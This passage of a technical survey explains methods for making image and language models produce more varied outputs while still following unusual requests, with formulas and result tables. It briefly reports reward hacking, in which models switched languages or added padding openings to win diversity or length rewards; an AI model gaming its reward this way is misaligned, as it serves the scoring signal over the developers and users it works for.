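$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{good}}(x,c)+s\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{good}}(x,c)-\epsilon_{\text{weak}}(x,c)\big]$$

Both predictions use the prompt, so the difference between them mostly reflects drawing mistakes. Pushing along that difference can improve a picture without forcing it towards the most typical version of the prompt. For the same reason, it may do less to enforce an unusual request, so testers should check that pictures follow such requests before adopting the method.

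### Changing the starting noise

DivIn, the method proposed in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, leaves the drawing steps alone and changes the static from which a picture starts. For a given starting point $x$, the program makes two rough one-step estimates of the finished picture, one with the prompt and one without. The distance between them, $U(x)$, shows how strongly the prompt pulls from that point. Across 1,000 prompts, a strong pull went with less varied pictures (a rank correlation of −0.4). DivIn therefore moves the starting point towards a weaker pull:

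$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\big(\tau\nabla U(x)+x\big)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi$$

The term with $\nabla U$ reduces the pull, $\tau$ sets the weight of that term, and $\eta$ is the step size. The second $x$ in the brackets and the fresh random noise $\xi$ keep the result looking like ordinary static, which the model needs to draw properly. One step raised the drawing time by about 3%, from 0.754 to 0.779 seconds per picture.

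The same paper compared DivIn with two of the guidance methods. Recall and precision come from pictures of ImageNet classes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated. The other columns come from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generated four pictures for each of 500 prompts. CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Vendi score (maximum 4) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
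| Ordinary guidance | 0.503 | 0.833 | 1.80 | 34.04 |
| CADS | 0.528 | 0.832 | 1.88 | 33.97 |
| Middle noise levels only | 0.564 | 0.826 | 1.96 | 33.92 |
| DivIn | 0.569 | 0.825 | 1.86 | 34.01 |
| Middle noise levels and DivIn | 0.576 | 0.825 | 1.97 | 33.95 |

Every method increased variety with little loss of quality or average fit to the prompt, but the gains were modest. Even with the best combination, four pictures had only about as much variety as two different ones. On the newer model, guidance at middle noise levels did better than DivIn, and combining the two added almost nothing. Repeating the DivIn step ten times raised recall to 0.609 but made the pictures less realistic overall than ordinary guidance did.

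DivIn could make a model more likely to ignore unusual requests, because it looks for starting points where the prompt has less effect. The CLIP scores suggest that this does little harm on average, but the model could still have stopped drawing the requested feature for a few of the 500 prompts.

#### Choosing a whole batch together

To make a batch of pictures more varied, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, adjust the starting noise for all of them together. Their method, DetNO, makes a rough one-step estimate of each picture, puts the similarities between the estimates in a table $S$, and changes the starting noise to increase the determinant of $S$. A second term keeps each estimate close to what it was before the change. The program then draws the pictures as usual, without selecting from finished ones.

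The determinant detects repetition that the sum of pairwise similarities can miss. If three pictures have similarities of 0, 0.71 and 0.71 because the third is a blend of the other two, the determinant is zero. If all three similarities are 0.47, the sum is almost the same, but the determinant is 0.54 because no picture is a blend of the others.

| Model | Vendi score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
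|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (five pictures) | 4.74 → 4.80 | 30.91 → 31.14 | 0.109 → 0.109 |
| SDXL (three pictures) | 2.86 → 2.89 | 31.81 → 31.73 | 0.778 → 0.744 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (five pictures) | 4.25 → 4.40 | 31.88 → 31.86 | 1.050 → 1.011 |

These Vendi scores are close to their maximum even before the change, although Lee and colleagues show near-identical pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 with ordinary sampling. The similarity measure evidently counts small differences as variety, so the scores probably understate the visible improvement. The DetNO pictures were also more useful as training data. With one real photograph per breed, a pet classifier was right 54.2% of the time when the researchers added DetNO pictures and 52.2% when they added ordinary ones.

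The determinant contributed little in small batches. Replacing it with a sum over pairs, while keeping everything else the same, changed the score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 4.802 to 4.801. DetNO's lead over an earlier pairwise method grew steadily as the batch size rose from 3 to 16, so DetNO makes most sense for generating many pictures from one prompt. Each adjustment requires a prediction for every picture in the batch.

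### Rare outputs and rare requests

Most of these results concern default diversity. Zhang and colleagues asked for jokes about a topic or poems from an opening line, and the tests of CADS, DivIn and DetNO averaged over general prompts. Some of the DivIn prompts described complex scenes, but the published averages don't separate them from the rest. None of these figures shows how often a method produces an unusual detail that the prompt asked for, such as a glass table instead of a wooden one.

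A method that generates rare pictures may still not help with rare requests. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (Singh, Verma and Ojha, 2026) pushes pictures away from what a classifier rates as typical of a class. A stronger push raised recall but made the pictures less realistic. The method is meant to produce, for example, an unusual-looking dog when the user asks only for a dog. If the user asks for a dog with one particular unusual feature, a general push towards rarity could just as easily produce a different one.

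Lower guidance and repeated attempts have both been tested on explicit requests. The evidence for lower guidance is mostly unfavourable, both from Flow-Int and from the pictures of rare concepts in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation*. Repeated attempts look better, since keeping the best of 32 answers overcame most of the failures in *Inverse IFEval*.

### How many attempts to make

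If each attempt has a 10% chance of complying, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 0.754 seconds per picture, as in the DivIn tests, 22 pictures take about 17 seconds. Checking each picture and stopping at the first success reduces the average from 22 pictures to about nine, which take seven seconds to generate.

A compliance rate of 10% measured across many prompts can promise far more than repeated attempts deliver. All three cases in this table have the same average:

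| How compliance is spread | Success within 22 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 10% of the time | 90% of prompts |
| Half succeed 20% of the time, half never | 50% of prompts |
| One in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% of prompts |

In the last case, all 22 attempts at a prompt give essentially the same result, so 21 of them are wasted. Attempts can also repeat one another when they share a starting seed or reuse a stored answer. If only four of the 22 pictures are independent and the rest are copies, the chance of at least one success falls from 90% to 34%.

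Olmo 3 shows the effect on programming problems. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model solved 87.7% of them on a single attempt and the Instruct model 81.2%. With 16 attempts per problem, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Most of Think's failures were on problems where another attempt usually failed too.

More varied sampling can therefore help with an unusual request if it makes failures less uniform without lowering each attempt's chance of compliance. Raising that chance from 10% to 10.3% would offset DivIn's 3% increase in drawing time. If a method lowered it from 10% to 8%, a 90% chance of getting at least one compliant output would take 28 attempts rather than 22.

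Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose an automatic judge passes 95% of compliant pictures and 5% of the others. When only 10% of pictures comply, almost a third of those it passes will be wrong, so a person should check the final choice. If all 22 attempts fail and show the same wooden table, another 22 will probably fail too, so it is better to reword the request, attach a drawing or try another model.

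## Changing the training to keep rare outputs

Prompts and samplers help only people who know how to use them. Developers can instead change the training so that ordinary requests produce a wider range of outputs. They can alter the objective, the reward, the examples or the pairs of answers that the model learns from.

### Training on many answers from one source

Spectrum Tuning, proposed by Sorensen and colleagues, trains a base model on collections of answers from a single source. The source might be one person's survey responses, a set of poems in one form, or random draws from a bell curve. Each training step works like this:

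1. Take a description of one source and a set of its outputs, with an input for each output that needs one, such as the survey question.
2. Put the outputs in random order and join everything into one long text, with an end marker after each output.
3. Train the model to predict only the outputs and end markers, not the description or the inputs.
4. In a fifth of the texts, leave out the description and skip the first output as well, because nothing indicates what it should be.

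The training goes through the data only once. More passes could let the model memorise particular outputs and become overconfident in them. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it does best by adjusting to the examples it has already seen.

The table shows the yield, meaning the number of different valid answers out of 100, on the 22 tasks that a program can check. Each figure is an average over Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

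| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, the Spectrum-tuned models produced valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those answers were unique. The instruction-tuned models produced valid answers more than 70% of the time, but only about 5% of the valid answers from Gemma and Qwen were unique, and about 30% of those from Llama. The base models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. Three examples removed most of the base models' disadvantage, so the main benefit of Spectrum Tuning over a base model is that the tuned model works from a description alone.

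Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the models could adapt to examples from sources outside the training data. On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was similar in ten, higher in three and lower in two. On the World Values Survey, for example, the trained Gemma model's accuracy was 42.6% and its base model's was 42.1%. The method therefore mostly preserves a base model's ability to adapt, which ordinary instruction tuning often weakens.

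Spectrum Tuning also worked on instruction-tuned models, which had already lost variety. Their yield from a description rose from 11.7 to 33.4. The content of the data mattered too. With about 3,900 training texts in the same format, ordinary tasks with one right answer gave a yield of 12.7, while Spectrum Tuning's own data gave 21.8.

The added variety comes with weaker performance as an assistant. On general capability tests, the Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as base models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. When people judged Gemma's chat answers, Spectrum Tuning produced the largest number of distinct, usable answers to one set of open-ended prompts, but it did no better than the base model on prompts from the Infinity-Chat project. Many of those prompts contained precise requirements, such as "In five words", which the Spectrum-tuned models often failed to meet.

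### Preferring rare answers among the good ones

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the usual DPO training but change which answers it compares. Ordinary DPO on a model's own outputs often prefers the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, takes these steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of answers and score each with a reward model.
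2. Put answers near the top of the range of scores in a "good" group and answers near the bottom in a "bad" group. A setting $\rho$ fixes how much of the range each group covers.
3. Train the model to prefer the rarest good answer to the most common bad one.

At $\rho=0$ this is the same as comparing the best answer with the worst, and at $\rho=50\%$ every answer belongs to one of the groups. The developer can define rarity by the model's own probabilities, by how often the words appear in the pool, or by asking another language model.

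In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every answer in the correct format counted as equally good, so the training could reject a common name just because it was common. The table shows results from 10,000 attempts, for versions of the model that generated new answers throughout training.

| Model | Different values per valid answer | Correct format | Quality score |
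|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the percentage-point difference between DivPO and DPO, and DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. But the researchers trained and tested on the same prompt, so this result does not show that the variety carries over to other requests.

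A second test does use new prompts. The models listed five words for a story with each of 1,000 titles outside the training set. At $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, with a quality score 6.4% lower. Much of that variety disappeared when the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories. The stories from DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and their quality was 2.3% lower.

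DivPO can only promote answers that appear in its pool. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, makes the same point about preference tuning in general. With 100 samples per prompt, an answer with a 1% probability has a 63% chance of appearing in the pool, but one with a 0.1% probability has only a 10% chance.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

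Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives a separate setting to each of the two effects that $\beta$ controls in the usual penalty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]+\lambda H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy, which is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is larger when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The best distribution is

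$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/\lambda}\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda=\beta$ recovers the standard optimum. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the influence of both the reference model's probabilities and small differences in reward. The table shows two calculated cases with $\beta=0.1$. In one, the reference model generates one joke fifteen times as often as another with the same reward. In the other, it generates two answers equally often, and 80% of raters prefer one of them.

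| $\lambda$ | Odds between the two jokes | Share of the answer that 80% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 15 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 3.9 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 80% |

This works like raising the temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens, so better answers stay more likely than worse ones. Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences and compared their method with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. Their method gave a better trade-off than temperature alone in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure, and it beat the other sampling methods they tried in six. Quality still fell when $\lambda$ was large, and results were best well below $\lambda=1$. On the hardest school maths problems, the method beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

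Increasing entropy does not fix ignored requests. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to an unusual request, one that follows it and one that ignores it, and the reference model follows it 30% of the time. If both answers get the same reward, doubling $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises compliance from 30% to 40%. If following the request gets 0.3 more reward, the same change lowers compliance from 90% to 75%. In this simple case, increasing $\lambda$ moves compliance towards 50% but never past it.

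*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) goes further and maximises entropy alone, subject to a minimum level of quality. One version drops the reference model. In that version, if the constraint applies to average reward, equally rewarded answers become equally likely, however rare they were before. Only the reward then excludes nonsense, because there is no longer a penalty for departing from the reference model.

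### Replacing the penalty

Other researchers keep a single penalty but change its form. The standard one is the reverse KL divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to a family of alternatives:

$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]$$

With $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the choice $f(u)=u\log u$ gives reverse KL and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives forward KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two, uses $f(u)=u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$. At the optimum, the reward satisfies

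$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)+\text{constant}$$

For forward KL this becomes $\pi^*=\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(m-r)$, where $m$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the 80/20 raters at $\beta=0.1$, the minority's answer keeps a share of 3.5%, compared with 0.0001% under reverse KL. Like reverse KL, forward KL leaves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

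According to Lanchantin and colleagues, reverse KL gave the best accuracy but the least variety in experiments by Wang and colleagues, while forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy. But *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties improved both pass@1 and pass@k in reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that the direction of the KL divergence does not determine how many peaks the optimum has, but it can still affect training before the model reaches that optimum. Forward KL keeps training the model on the reference model's answers, including ones it has stopped giving. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or replacing the usual penalty often makes training unstable and can lower pass@1 or lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward.

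### Dividing the reward by the probability

Inverse probability scaling corrects the tendency of common outcomes to gain faster than rare ones with the same reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that outcome $i$ earns $r_i/p_i$. In their idealised model, the score $z_i$ that determines its probability then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

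The probabilities stop changing when each is proportional to its reward. In the earlier example, where the model answers "1" 30% of the time and "2" 20% of the time, the rates of change are 0.4 for "1", 0.6 for "2" and −1 for the wrong answer. The rarer correct answer now gains faster, and training ends with an even split between the two correct answers.

The program estimates each outcome's probability from how often it appears in a batch, and sets a minimum for that estimate so that a very rare outcome doesn't get an enormous reward. Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions that a program can list. The table shows the share of valid solutions that each trained model found.

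| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Gene interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a related test on designing molecules, the new method produced 7,371 different molecules above a fixed quality threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established method.

The results depended on settings such as batch size. On the cause-and-effect puzzle, with the same minimum probability, a batch of 16 gave 43.9% and a batch of 32 gave 25.6%. The method also requires outcomes that repeat. If a batch contains 16 different stories, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so every reward grows by the same factor and the relative rewards don't change. To use the method on stories, a developer would first have to group similar ones.

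Making probability proportional to reward can also favour bad answers if there are enough of them. One good answer with a reward of 1 would get only 9% of the probability if there were also 100 bad answers with a reward of 0.1 each. Bad answers therefore need a reward of zero or very close to it.

### Bonuses for being different

A developer can also reward variety directly, but a model can then earn the bonus by writing something irrelevant. Suppose the prompt is "Suggest a material for a garden table", and most answers in the batch name some kind of wood. In the table of invented scores, each answer's total is its quality score plus twice its distance from its nearest neighbour.

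| Answer | Quality | Distance | Reward without a gate | Reward with a gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oak" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| "Glass" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| "Thursday" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Without a gate, "Thursday" gets the highest score. The gate limits the bonus to answers with a quality of at least 0.5, which puts "Glass" first. Halving the weight of the bonus would also put "Glass" first without a gate, by 1.2 to 1.0, but the right weight would differ between prompts.

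*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds such a gate into a method called MoDA. During training, the model answers each prompt under six system prompts, which say only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. Each answer $i$ earns

$$R_i=a\,q_i+b\,g_i\,d_i-\text{penalties}$$

where $q_i$ is a quality reward, $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest of the other five answers, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Using the nearest answer stops five identical answers from earning a bonus because the sixth is different. After training, a user can supply role numbers to get varied answers or leave them out to get the model's standard behaviour.

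The threshold adapts to each prompt. The researchers score five answers from the original model and set

$$\tau=s_{\min}+k\,(s_{\max}-\bar s)$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar s$ are the lowest, highest and average scores, and $k$ is a constant. If the scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and $k$ were 0.2, the threshold would be 2.6, and four of the five original answers would pass. This is a low bar for unusual requests. If the original model ignored the request all five times, new answers that also ignored it could pass easily and earn a bonus for ignoring it in different ways.

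The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The variety scores are averages over four collections of creative and scientific prompts, and the last column shows average accuracy on seven general tests.

| Model | Distance in meaning | Vendi score | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.164 | 2.01 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 2.79 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 3.90 | 73.2% |

More than 80% of MoDA's gain in accuracy came from two of the seven tests, those on common sense and popular misconceptions. On one set of creative prompts with reasoning turned on, the distance between answers rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but their quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

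Models could still game the training. Without a penalty for mixing languages, quality dropped in some cases because models switched language to make their answers look different. GLM-4-9B learned to add needless openings such as "As a model..." because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. A version trained only for variety had the most varied answers, but its accuracy fell sharply when it used the roles.

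More varied answers can fit a prompt less well, as one of the paper's examples shows. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Some of these are doubtful answers to the prompt, and the four titles containing "night" suggest that MoDA still favored similar titles.

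### Did the models still follow instructions?

The main experiments on these methods did not measure compliance with unusual requests. The tests by Slocum and colleagues covered chat, maths and multiple-choice questions, and those by Sinha and colleagues checked whether solutions obeyed the rules of a puzzle. *Forty Shades of Blue* does include IFEval, the test of ordinary format instructions. These scores are again for Qwen3-8B without reasoning:

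| Model | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.4% |
| DivPO | 77.3% |
| MoDA, without role numbers | 76.9% |
| DARLING, its own training recipe | 73.0% |
| DARLING, MoDA's training prompts | 53.0% |

DARLING is an earlier method that multiplies a quality score by a variety score. Researchers developing a rival method trained these versions, so they may not show DARLING at its best. Even so, the drop to 53% shows that a method meant to increase variety can badly damage instruction-following. DivPO and MoDA did little harm on this test but did not improve compliance. The MoDA score also doesn't measure how well the model follows instructions when it uses the roles.

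### Training for compliance itself

A developer whose model ignores unusual requests needs to reward it directly for following them. There is less evidence for this approach than for restoring variety, and several of the ideas below are still proposals.

Developers have already trained image models with **a separate reward for following the prompt**. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) replaces a single preference score with explicit criteria, which a fixed judge uses to give a pass-or-fail signal. This reward varied much less during training than the rewards from ordinary reward models. But even a stable reward protects an unusual request only if the criteria include the requested feature. Otherwise, an attractive wooden table could still pass when the prompt asked for a glass one.

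The compliance reward also has to be large enough. In the earlier illustration, the reference model obeys 30% of the time, the typicality bias is 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$. If the appeal score favours the disobedient answer by 0.5, the model needs a compliance reward of 0.75 to reach 50% compliance and about 1.05 to reach 95%. If the checker passes 85% of obedient answers and 10% of disobedient ones, the average difference in reward between them falls to three quarters of what was intended, so 95% compliance would require a reward of about 1.4.

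**Keeping disputed ratings.** Song describes some methods that select pairs with a clear winner and others that seek out uncertain cases. One method, MMPO, trains on the strength of each preference instead of treating every comparison alike. Keeping disagreement in the data is therefore practical, but nobody has shown that it makes models follow unusual requests. It may also have little effect unless developers change the standard objective, which can make a model almost certain to produce what the majority prefers. Developers could separate differences in taste from careless rating by collecting several ratings per pair and asking raters separately which answer follows the prompt and which is more appealing.

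**Plural and personal rewards.** *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work arguing that a single score may not represent a population with different tastes. One alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, learns separate rewards for groups of raters and improves the result for the worst-off group. If 80% of raters want only bright pictures and 20% want only gloomy ones, maximising the average reward gives bright pictures every time, while maximising the worse-off group's reward gives an even mixture.

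That would make the default more varied, but it would not ensure that the model produces a gloomy picture when asked for one. A personal reward could make this less likely, because someone who usually likes bright pictures may want a gloomy one today. The explicit request should therefore count for more than the user's past preferences. Spectrum Tuning is a tested way to adapt to individuals without a separate reward model, since much of its data consists of several answers from the same person. The tests measured how well the tuned models predicted people's answers, not whether they followed people's instructions.

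The most direct proposal is to add unusual instructions to the training data. A developer could write pairs of equally well-written answers in which the preferred one follows an unusual request and the rejected one gives the typical output. If the request is for an unrhymed poem, the rejected answer would be a good rhymed one. The data should also include the ordinary request with the preference reversed, so that the model learns to follow the prompt rather than to avoid rhyme.

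To test this, the developer should keep some kinds of unusual request out of the training data entirely, because a model trained on unrhymed poems and uncommented code might learn only those two exceptions and still write a list when asked for a paragraph. Comparing the model with a copy trained on the same number of ordinary instructions would show whether the unusual ones caused any improvement.
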